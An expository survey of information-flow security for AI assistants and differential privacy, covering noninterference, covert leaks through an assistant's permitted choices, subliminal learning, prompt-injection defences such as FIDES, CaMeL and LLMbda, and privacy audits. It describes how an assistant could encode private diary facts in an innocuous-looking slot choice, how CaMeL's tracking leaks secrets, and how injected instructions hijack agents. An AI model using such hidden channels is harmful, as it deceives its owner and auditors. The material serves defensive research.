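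Most programs take their coin tosses from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a short random seed into a long sequence. This is harmless in a program that prints coin tosses unrelated to the secret, even if the observer knows the seed, but it matters when the randomness has to hide something. A generator with a 128-bit seed has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs. If a program uses them to encrypt 1,000-bit messages by exclusive-or, each message can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ciphertexts, and the set it can produce differs between messages. The program therefore violates probabilistic noninterference even if no attack is feasible. Cryptographers accept a weaker condition, that no efficient procedure can tell the messages apart, and Clarkson and Schneider observe that this is a hyperproperty too.

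Testing a program cannot replace knowing its probabilities. If a program prints 1 in 50% of runs with one secret and 51% with another, an auditor needs about 20,000 runs with each secret just to make the difference twice its standard error. A difference one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many runs, and no number of runs can establish that the difference is exactly zero. The same limit applies to an auditor who samples replies from a language model, since those are also generated at random.

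## An assistant trained under a permissive specification

Language models usually sample their replies, so the results about coin-tossing programs apply to assistants built on them. But developers describe which actions are acceptable, and training, rather than hand-written code, determines how the assistant chooses among them, including how it uses a secret.

Let S(l) be the set of visible actions that the specification permits for a public input l, such as an invitation and a shared calendar. The assistant also reads a secret h, such as its owner's private diary. Under its trained policy f, it picks the action f(l, h) from S(l). The specification allows every action in S(l) with every secret, and the trained policy keeps only some of these traces, so training is a form of refinement. The calculations about this assistant illustrate the earlier definitions and do not come from published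 work.

### Two bits in a choice of four slots

Suppose the shared calendar shows four free slots, at 9, 11, 2 and 4, and the assistant may propose any of them. The diary holds two private facts: whether the owner has a medical appointment that week, and whether she has a job interview. The assistant could propose 9 if she has neither, 11 if she has only the appointment, 2 if she has only the interview, and 4 if she has both. Every proposal is a free slot, so an auditor who checks replies one at a time finds nothing wrong, but a colleague who knows this rule learns both facts from one reply.

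A reply can carry up to log₂ |S(l)| bits, where |S(l)| is the number of permitted actions, so a choice of four slots can carry 2 bits. Of the 4⁴ = 256 deterministic rules for turning the four possible diaries into slots, only 4 ignore the diary, and 24 reveal it completely. Free text can carry far more, such as 20 bits in an email with 20 places where either of two wordings would do.

Sampling does not remove the problem. A model that samples usually gives every permitted reply a nonzero probability, so it satisfies generalized noninterference however much it leaks. Suppose it picks the first of two slots with probability 51% for one diary and 49% for the other. Each sampled reply then reveals only about 0.0003 bits. If the developers switch to always sending the most probable reply, a common setting, the same model reveals a full bit.

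### Why reward can favor the leak

In reinforcement learning, a training procedure scores a model's actions and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the assistant may propose a morning or an afternoon meeting. The owner has a private appointment in one of the two slots, with equal probability, and the other slot, h, is free. The owner gives a reward of 1 if the assistant proposes h and 0 if it doesn't.

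A trained policy that ignores h and proposes the morning with probability a earns an average reward of ½a + ½(1 − a) = 0.5, whatever the value of a. A policy that proposes h earns 1. The specification allows both, so ordinary training for reward favors the policy that reveals where the appointment is. The owner need not intend this, since she rates only how convenient the meetings are.

Developers could subtract a penalty for leaking. If the assistant proposes the free slot with probability p, whichever slot that is, its average reward is p and it reveals 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. With a penalty of λ per bit, training maximizes

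p − λ(1 − H(p))

The maximum is at p/(1 − p) = 2^(1/λ). For λ = 1, p is 2/3 and each reply reveals 0.08 bits. For λ = 10, p is about 0.517 and each reply reveals about 0.0009 bits. No finite penalty brings the leak to zero, because near p = ½ the reward grows in proportion to p − ½, while the leak grows only in proportion to (p − ½)².

### What a new version inherits

Suppose the developers prove that one version of the assistant always proposes the morning and therefore satisfies observational determinism. That requirement is subset closed, so every refinement of this version satisfies it too. But a retrained version refines the specification S and need not refine the old version, so the proof may not apply to it.

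It almost never does. If two deterministic trained policies accept the same inputs, one can refine the other only if they are identical, because removing any trace would leave some input without a reply. If both versions sample and give every permitted reply a nonzero probability, they have the same possible replies. But a guarantee about possible replies does not limit how the probabilities depend on the diary. A guarantee about the probabilities does not carry over either, because a fully probabilistic program has no refinement except itself.

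The new version inherits only properties that hold for every refinement of S. These include trace properties, such as never proposing a slot that the shared calendar marks as busy. They include observational determinism only if S(l) contains a single visible action for each l, because with two permitted actions and two possible secrets, some refinement assigns a different action to each secret. The developers could follow the seL4 team and remove the choice of slot from S, for instance by requiring the earliest slot that the shared calendar shows as free.

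It might seem safer to list the replies that secure assistants give and allow nothing else. But this fails for the same reason as with the zero printer and the one printer. An assistant that always proposes the morning and one that always proposes the afternoon both keep the diary private, yet a list that contains all their traces also admits f = h. The requirement has to describe whole assistants:

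{ f : f(l, h) = f(l, h′) for all l, h and h′ }

An assistant that samples its outputs must satisfy probabilistic noninterference. The specification is then a set of systems, and each new version needs its own proof that it belongs to the set.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

Filters on training data often work as lists of allowed outputs, and experiments on "subliminal learning" show what can pass through them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

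1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another model, the student, on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The filter enforces a trace property because it accepts or rejects each answer separately. The teacher's preference corresponds to h and affects which of the allowed numbers the teacher tends to pick. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would predict different continuations. Hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect.

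The outputs need not be numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Students still became about 19 percentage points more likely to express the teacher's preference for dolphins, and 18 points more likely when the sentences contradicted that preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of the other kinds of training task it tested.

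The effect has mainly appeared when teacher and student start from the same base model, a limit that matters for the diary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between two different models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile and results from LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one of their tests, a Qwen model named wolves in about 9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of answers when given the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training, and in 13% when the prompt was empty. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The eight new tasks do not contradict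 this, because that work largely followed Cloud and colleagues' procedure, which uses LoRA for open models.

A colleague reading an email could not pick up a preference this way, because the colleague does not share the assistant's weights. The experiments still show that harmless content is poor evidence that a set of permitted outputs carries no other information, though they don't show that ordinary rewards teach assistants to encode diaries.

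### Withholding the secret

The simplest way to keep a boundary through retraining is to never give the assistant the diary. Every version then has the form f(l), so it satisfies the requirement whatever its training rewarded. The drawback is that the average reward stays at 0.5 in the example with two slots.

Withholding h does not prevent the assistant from revealing information about it if l contains a proxy for h. Suppose the shared calendar shows when the owner has booked a parking space, and these bookings identify the free slot 90% of the time. An assistant that follows the bookings earns 0.9. A colleague who has not seen the bookings learns 1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits about the appointment from the assistant's proposal, while one who has seen them learns nothing new. Noninterference holds in both cases, because changing the diary while keeping l fixed never changes the proposal.

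A reply based only on l cannot contain more information about h than l does. But an assistant may combine many public details that no colleague would have thought to connect. Developers who want to prevent this have to treat the proxy as secret too, or require replies to be statistically independent of h. Independence is stricter, and it depends on how proxies and secrets are related in the owner's life as well as on the assistant.

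Another option lets the assistant use the diary for the owner's benefit without using it in replies to anyone else. In secure multi-execution, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced in 2010, a system runs a program once for each level of secrecy. Here there would be two copies of the assistant:

- The public copy receives the invitation, the shared calendar and a blank diary. Only this copy can write to colleagues.
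- The private copy receives the real diary. It can write only to the owner.

The colleague always sees f(l, blank), which does not depend on h. This holds for any f, so no retraining can undo it. It also holds for an assistant that samples, provided the two copies draw separate random numbers and share no memory that the private copy can change. Running the public copy first also prevents the diary from delaying the reply.

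Running two copies roughly doubles the computation. The public copy may also propose a slot that clashes with the medical appointment. The private copy can warn the owner, who can decide whether to ask for another time, which would reveal that she is busy. An assistant that has rarely seen a blank diary in training may respond oddly to one, but this would affect the quality of its replies and not the secrecy of the diary.

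### Training on pairs of runs

Developers who do give the assistant the diary could train it on pairs of runs with the same invitation and different diaries, and penalize any difference between the replies. If the assistant samples its replies, the penalty should compare their probabilities, since two samples can differ by chance.

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents a related method for relations between runs in general. It turns a formula in HyperLTL, the logic that can refer to several runs at once, into a reward. In one task, two agents must reach their goals on a grid without ever occupying the same cell. At each step, the collision part of the reward is the distance between the agents minus 1, and a whole run gets the lowest of these values. A run with a collision therefore scores −1, and other runs score higher the farther apart the agents are at their closest.

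HypRL needs an extra step for formulas that combine "for all" and "there exists". In one example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula requires that for every firefighter path there exists a suitable medic path. HypRL replaces "there exists" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's, and learns that function.

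Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the same learning algorithm, both on its own and with a shield that blocks unsafe moves. They used four published grid maps. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal and the average number of collisions.

| Map | Learning alone | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, none | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
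| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, none | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, none | 12.5 steps, none |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, none | 23.2 steps, none |

HypRL found much shorter routes on three maps, but its agents still collided on two of them, while the shield always prevented collisions. HypRL maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, so it does not guarantee that every run will satisfy it. For a secrecy requirement, the equivalent of a collision is two diaries that produce different replies.

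None of the experiments concerns secrecy. HypRL trains a separate policy for each run in the formula, which suits agents with different roles, such as a firefighter and a medic. But noninterference compares two runs of the same assistant, so the method would have to use one trained policy for both. Training can cover only a tiny share of the possible pairs of diaries.

### Synthesizing a controller

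A synthesis algorithm constructs a system from its specification alone, without learning from examples. Finkbeiner gives a formula that suits the diary. It requires that, in any two runs, the outputs in a set C agree up to and including the step at which the inputs in a set A first differ. If A contains the invitation and the shared calendar, and C contains the reply, then the reply can depend only on the invitation and the calendar.

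No algorithm can decide for every HyperLTL formula whether some system satisfies it. The problem is undecidable even for formulas about two arbitrary runs, because they can express the design of distributed systems whose parts see different inputs. It becomes decidable if the developer limits the size of the system or supplies its possible states and steps in advance. In the second case, called controller synthesis, the algorithm only has to remove some of the steps that the system controls.

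Finkbeiner describes an algorithm that combines this with an ordinary specification. It first finds the most permissive strategy that satisfies the trace properties, then removes steps until the hyperproperty also holds. For the assistant with two slots, the most permissive strategy allows both proposals with both diaries. The algorithm can remove both afternoon proposals or both morning ones, which leaves a constant reply. It must not remove one of each, since that could leave f = h.

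This approach starts from the permissive specification and still produces a secure system. But it needs a finite model of everything the system can do, and a large language model is too big and too poorly understood to serve as one. A developer could more realistically synthesize a small controller that sits between the language model and its tools.

### Rechecking every version

If a guarantee does not carry over, developers can test each version before they release it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) offers a model for such tests. It keeps the trusted instruction and the information the agent may reveal fixed, changes one untrusted input, and checks whether a protected part of the response or action changes. A test for the diary would change the diary entry instead. Allowing for permitted leakage is useful here because the owner may let colleagues learn that she is busy but not why.

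Such tests can expose a leak but cannot rule one out. *PACE* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, defines what must be secured as the whole family of probability distributions over runs, one for each context. A context includes the request, outside text, tool results, stored data and possibly a secret. No audit can cover every context, so *PACE* uses probabilistic noninterference, with a small tolerance δ, as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

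Sampling adds to the work of an audit, because the auditor needs many runs to detect a small difference in probabilities and must repeat them for each context and each update.

### Rules outside the model

Developers can control what leaves a model instead of trying to predict what the model will do. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to everything computed from that data, and checks labels before data leaves the system. The same method can address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that an assistant will obey them. Preventing this requires keeping untrusted data from influencing important actions, just as secrecy requires keeping secret data from influencing public outputs.

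*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. If a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can query a second, isolated model about the contents. FIDES can restrict the answer to true or false, which carries at most one bit, and a security rule may then allow that answer to influence an important action. One bit is too little to carry an injected instruction, but it is enough to reveal whether the owner has a medical appointment.

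For secrecy, Costa and colleagues prove a condition called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It requires runs that make the same sequence of tool calls to have the same public effects. It does not cover what an observer can learn from which calls the assistant makes. If "accept" and "decline" are separate tools, an assistant that chooses between them based on what it reads in the diary satisfies explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after a call that may read a secret.

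FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injection attacks. A basic agent without security checks allowed 152 attacks to succeed, by the researchers' own count after removing misjudged cases. With checks, neither the basic agent nor FIDES allowed any. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, with GPT-4o as the model.

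| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 more with the stronger model o1. These results mostly measure protection against hostile input and provide little evidence of how much a cooperative assistant would reveal through its choices.

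### A branch that does not run

CaMeL, which researchers also published in 2025, separates the work differently. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted data for that program but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in its tracking. One is a variant of an example from the 1970s. Adapted to the diary, it looks like this:

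```
busy = True
flag = True
if diary: flag = False
if flag:  busy = False
if busy:  decline()
```

Suppose the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it. If the diary lists an appointment, the third line sets `flag` to false and marks it secret. The fourth line's branch does not run, so `busy` stays true and public, and the assistant declines. If the diary is empty, the third line changes nothing, so `flag` stays public. The fourth line then sets `busy` to false, `busy` stays public, and the assistant does not decline. In both runs `busy` is public and equals the diary bit, because an interpreter that tracks only the current run cannot account for what the other branch would have done.

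CaMeL also retries a program after an error. Whether a security check stops an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal at most one bit of it. The retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so a program can reveal the whole secret through repeated attempts.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. It stops a run as soon as a branch that depends on a secret tries to change public data. It also labels the conversation with the model, so once a secret enters, every later response counts as secret. A program can open a side conversation for the secret and discard that conversation afterwards.

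A proof in the theorem prover Lean shows that every program in the language satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. For any two inputs that look alike to the observer, let μ and ν be the respective probabilities of the visible results. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or are cut short by a check. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities, ω, that adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result. If all runs finish, μ and ν must therefore be equal.

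The condition gives a strong guarantee only for programs that rarely fail to finish. Suppose a program prints its secret bit half the time and otherwise never finishes. An ω that gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each satisfies the condition, yet any output reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two cases is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is ½ here.

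The proof holds for any model that assigns a probability to each response, so it covers sampling, and developers can retrain or replace the model without redoing the proof. They still have to label the data correctly and put checks on every tool that sends something out.

### What enforcement costs

Garby and colleagues ran Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 with its security checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31, while CaMeL completed 34 with the checks off and 18 with them on. Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

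Some of this is due to an exception in Randori that lets programs endorse untrusted data, or declare it trustworthy, as long as they decide to do so before they see the data. Some tasks require endorsement, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of such a file with a fraudulent payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked both attacks but completed only 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data cannot release secrets, so the exception does not weaken the protection of the diary.

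Their results partly answer Costa and colleagues' objection that noninterference is too restrictive, but only on one set of tasks. They do not remove the conflict in the example with two slots. If the reply may not depend on the diary, no enforcement method can raise the average reward above 0.5. To exceed that, the owner must decide to release the information, and a system can make that decision explicit and limit it to particular facts.

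Protecting each agent separately is also not enough when agents work together. As in McLean's work on composition, the guarantee has to cover the connected system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL and found that the combination was open to prompt injection. One agent treated a piece of text as untrusted, but the next received it as part of its instructions and trusted it. Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this remedy, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 12.9% without CaMeL.

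All these methods control what a model receives and sends while it runs. They rely on the model itself being the same whatever the secret is. If developers have trained it on the owner's diary, the secret may already be in the weights, which have no labels. Differential privacy is meant to limit that kind of leak.

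## A noisy count: differential privacy

A published statistic, like a trained model, summarizes many people's records. Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. If the count rises from 412 to 413 in a week when one new patient registered, anyone who knows who registered can infer the diagnosis. The clinic can make this inference unreliable by adding a random number to each count. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, measures how much protection the noise provides.

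Let M be a randomized program that takes a database and publishes a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Either database can be D, so the inequality limits the difference in both directions. One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most about 1% when ε = 0.01, and by a factor of up to about 148 when ε = 5. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives an equivalent version in terms of beliefs. Whatever an observer knew beforehand, seeing the result can change their odds between D and D′ by a factor of at most e^ε.

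Differential privacy is a hyperproperty of probabilistic systems, which Clarkson and Schneider encode as sets of traces. It is not a trace property, for the same reason that noninterference isn't. The zero printer and the one printer both satisfy it, but the copier does not. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) lists differential privacy together with probabilistic noninterference.

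### Randomized response

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person privately tosses a fair coin. If it shows heads, she answers truthfully. If it shows tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

| True answer | Probability of saying "yes" | Probability of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 1/4 |
| no | 1/4 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |

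Each reply is three times as likely with one true answer as with the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. *HyperPCTL* (2018) expresses this comparison as a formula in the logic of the same name. If an observer thought there was a 10% chance that someone had cheated, a "yes" raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance.

This is the coin-tossing program discussed earlier, with q = 1/2. For other values of q, ε = ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)). For example, ε is about 2.94 for q = 0.9, and no finite ε is large enough for q = 1.

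The researchers can still estimate the share of people who have cheated. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 + p/2. With 3,000 "yes" replies from 10,000 people, they estimate p at 10%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014), by Gilles Barthe and colleagues, calls differential privacy a "probabilistic 2-safety property" because its definition compares two runs of a randomized program. Each run stands for a whole probability distribution, so two ordinary traces may not be enough to prove a violation. Proving that the survey violates the definition for ε = 1 requires four traces: the two in which a cheater says "yes" and the two in which an honest taxpayer says "no".

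### Why ε cannot be zero

If ε is 0, the program must give each result with the same probability on any two databases that differ in one person's data. The same is then true of any two databases, because changing one person's data at a time can turn one into the other. The program therefore satisfies probabilistic noninterference, with the whole database as the secret. But its results have the same probabilities whether none of the clinic's patients have diabetes or all of them do, so no one can learn from them how common diabetes is.

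With a positive ε, small differences can accumulate across people. If two databases differ in k people, the probability of a result can differ by a factor of up to e^(kε). For ε = 0.01, that limit is about 1.01 for one person and about 22,000 for 1,000 people, so a result can reveal a lot about a large group while revealing little about any one member.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Suppose developers train an assistant on a diary with 100 entries about the same illness, and protect each entry separately. The limit for all the entries together is e^(100ε), so the assistant may still reveal the illness.

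When a program publishes several results from the same data, their ε values add up. In the example of the scheduler that knows a secret bit and slightly biases a coin, each result has an ε of about 0.083, so 1,600 results total about 133. This limit is safe but loose. It would allow an observer to be nearly certain of the bit, but one who guesses the bit from the majority of results is right about 95% of the time. According to *Formalization of security*, a variant called Rényi differential privacy gives tighter totals.

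### A proof that pairs two runs

Suppose the clinic adds a whole number y to its count, choosing each y with probability proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Database D contains 412 patients with diabetes, and D′ contains 413. A proof of privacy can pair the random draws in a run on D with those in a run on D′:

1. Pair each run on D that draws y with the run on D′ that draws y − 1.
2. The paired runs publish the same number, because 412 + y = 413 + (y − 1).
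3. The size of y − 1 exceeds the size of y by at most 1, so y is at most e^ε times as likely as y − 1.
4. Each published number is therefore at most e^ε times as likely with D as with D′. Adding up the numbers in S gives the inequality in the definition.

The opposite direction works the same way. Such a pairing is called an approximate coupling, and its privacy parameter here is ε. *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2017) also describes null couplings, which pair equally likely draws and have parameter 0. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) handles longer programs by choosing a coupling for each pair of random draws, showing that the outputs match, and adding up the parameters.

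Barthe and colleagues developed this method in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) to handle programs for which adding up the ε values of the parts is not enough. For example, suppose the clinic adds noise to the counts of 100 diagnoses and publishes only the name of the diagnosis with the highest noisy count. One patient may change every count by 1, so simple addition gives a total of 100ε. A coupling proof gives 2ε:

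1. Take any diagnosis that wins in the run on D.
2. Give the other 99 counts the same noise in both runs, which costs nothing.
3. Make the winner's noise larger by 2 in the run on D′, which costs 2ε.
4. The winner's noisy count is now at least 1 higher than before, while the others have risen by at most 1, so the same diagnosis wins.

Barthe and colleagues' 2014 method resembles self-composition, but it runs the two copies of the program in lockstep instead of one after the other.

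### What the last digits reveal

The standard way to publish a number privately is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random real number x with probability density e^(−|x|/λ)/(2λ), where λ = 1/ε for a count. The coupling argument for whole numbers also works for real numbers, so the mechanism is private, but Mironov showed that the usual implementation isn't private.

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which has 53 significant binary digits and therefore leaves gaps between the numbers it can represent. A typical program picks U at random from evenly spaced fractions between 0 and 1, calculates λ ln U, and chooses the sign at random. The logarithm makes the spacing uneven, so after rounding, some floating-point numbers result from several values of U and others from none. Adding the true count shifts this pattern, so the results that are impossible for a count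 of 412 differ from those that are impossible for a count of 413.

Mironov illustrates the problem with noise that is always even. An odd result then proves that the count was odd, however large the noise is. He also compares counts of 0 and 1 in an actual floating-point example with ε = 1/3. The result 1.5 + 2·2⁻⁵² can come only from a count of 1, and 1.5 + 3·2⁻⁵² only from a count of 0. These results first differ in the sixteenth decimal place, where a reader would expect only noise.

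This is a case of the refinement paradox. The ideal mechanism can produce every result from every database, so it satisfies generalized noninterference. The floating-point program can produce only some of these results, so it refines the ideal mechanism in the ordinary sense, but which results it can produce depends on the secret. It isn't a refinement in McIver and Morgan's probabilistic model, because it changes the probabilities.

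Adding more noise does not help. With λ = 1,000,000, the nominal ε is one millionth, but a single result rules out one of the counts 100 and 101 almost 40% of the time. All four general-purpose systems that Mironov examined had the flaw. He attacked one of them, PINQ, by asking how many records began with each character, then with each pair of characters, and so on. Each reply ruled out about 40% of the wrong counts. He reconstructed a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total nominal ε below one millionth.

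Two simple repairs fail:

- **Rounding the noise before adding it.** If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and the true values for two databases differ by 2⁻³³, the databases never give the same result.
- **Making every floating-point number possible as noise.** The addition itself rounds. Adding noise to 1 can give a result between 0 and 1/2 only if that result is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, while adding noise to 0 can also give results in between.

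Mironov's solution, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise and then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ. It replaces any result beyond a limit ±B with that limit. For ε = 0.1, λ is 10 and Λ is 16, so the clinic would publish only multiples of 16. Rounding adds an error of at most 8, which is less than the average size of the noise.

He proved that the mechanism's ε is at most 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹B/λ, provided B is between λ and 2⁴⁶λ. If B is a million, this bound exceeds the intended 0.1 by less than a billionth. The proof requires exactly rounded arithmetic and a generator that can produce every floating-point number between 0 and 1. A clinic that publishes only counts can avoid the problem by using whole-number noise, as in the coupling proof.

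Floating-point arithmetic can also make one person's influence larger than it would be in exact arithmetic. In Mironov's example, a computer starts with 2³⁰, adds 2³⁰ copies of −2⁻²³, and correctly gets 2³⁰ − 128. If one person raises the starting number by 1, neighboring floating-point numbers are too far apart for the small subtractions to register. The result is 2³⁰ + 1, so the sum has risen by 129 instead of 1. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes later attacks that use floating-point errors and timing.

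### An audit that disproved a privacy claim

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but it applies to the software only if the code matches the proof's assumptions. A privacy audit runs the software and estimates a lower limit on ε. If the audit's lower limit is above the proved upper limit, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) reports such a contradiction in public code for training neural networks. The code's developers claimed ε = 0.21 for a model that recognized handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. As is usual in machine learning, the claim used a relaxed definition that adds a small number δ, here 10⁻⁵, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

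Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabeled image. They guessed that a model had been trained with the extra image if its error on that image was below a threshold. This was true of 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23. After allowing for chance, they concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79.

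The cause was a mistake in scaling the noise. The training method limits how much each image can change the model in one step, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the limit by the number of images in a batch, 4,096, although an earlier calculation had already accounted for the batch size. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code.

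Just 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, and this would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. But a failed attack would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible extra image and every method of guessing.

Tramèr and colleagues treated the software as a black box and had to inspect the code separately to find the error. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes grey-box audits that examine the parts of a privacy library, so that a failed test also indicates where the error is.

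### Thousands of comparisons in one training run

Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, solve this problem by testing many examples at once:

1. The auditor prepares a set of test examples, called canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
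2. The developers train one model.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, for example by measuring how well the model fits it.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin tosses.

Before training, the odds that a canary is in the data are 1:1. If the training method is ε-differentially private, seeing the model can raise these odds to at most e^ε:1, even for someone who knows which other canaries are in the data. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues proved that the chance of getting at least any given number of guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with exactly this probability. Randomized response reaches this bound, so no tighter one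 is possible without further assumptions. If δ is positive, the bound needs a correction.

For ε = ln 3, each guess has at most a 75% chance of being right. The auditor would then get 83 or more out of 100 guesses right at most about 4% of the time. If the auditor gets 83 right, they can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is above ln 3.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries and full access to the training process. For proved upper limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they reported lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. With the upper limit at 8, the canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%.

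An auditor who sees one declined invitation has nothing to compare it with. In this audit, independent coin tosses decide which canaries enter the training data, so the auditor can compare the included canaries with those left out. The canaries' scores need not be independent of one another, but the auditor must control which canaries are included.

### What a low score can miss

The audit gives only a lower limit on leakage, so a low result does not certify that a training method is private. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, demonstrate this with three algorithms for which no finite ε is large enough:

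- Name and Shame publishes one randomly chosen record. It completely exposes one person but says nothing about the others, so most of the auditor's guesses are no better than chance.
- All or Nothing publishes the entire database with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is only 1/2 + p/2, because a single run will probably miss the leak.
- XOR publishes the exclusive-or of all the bits in the database. Someone who knows every bit but one can calculate the last, but an auditor who has to guess more than two bits is right only half the time.

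Many runs on a well-chosen pair of databases would eventually expose all three. Keinan and colleagues proved that these cases are the only kinds of gap between the best possible one-run audit and the true ε. They consider the XOR problem, called interference, especially important for neural networks, because training mixes the effects of many examples. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin tosses as a message sent over a noisy channel and works out when one run is enough to recover it. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) presents canaries that are easier to detect and interfere less with one another.

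Other work extracts more information from the same run. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that a yes-or-no guess discards the strength of the evidence, so they add up the canaries' signals instead. The total is approximately normally distributed, which raises the lower limit if the auditor can observe the training steps. Audits based only on the finished model are much looser, and *UniAud* (2025) is one attempt to improve them. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) tries to make the guesses more accurate.

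Some published lower limits were too high. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues found in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) that many auditors try several thresholds, or several numbers of guesses, and report the highest resulting limit, which favors lucky results. In simulations of audits with many runs, the reported limit exceeded the true value up to 19.4% of the time, although the stated error rate was 5%. Tramèr and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing their threshold with separate models, which they then discarded.

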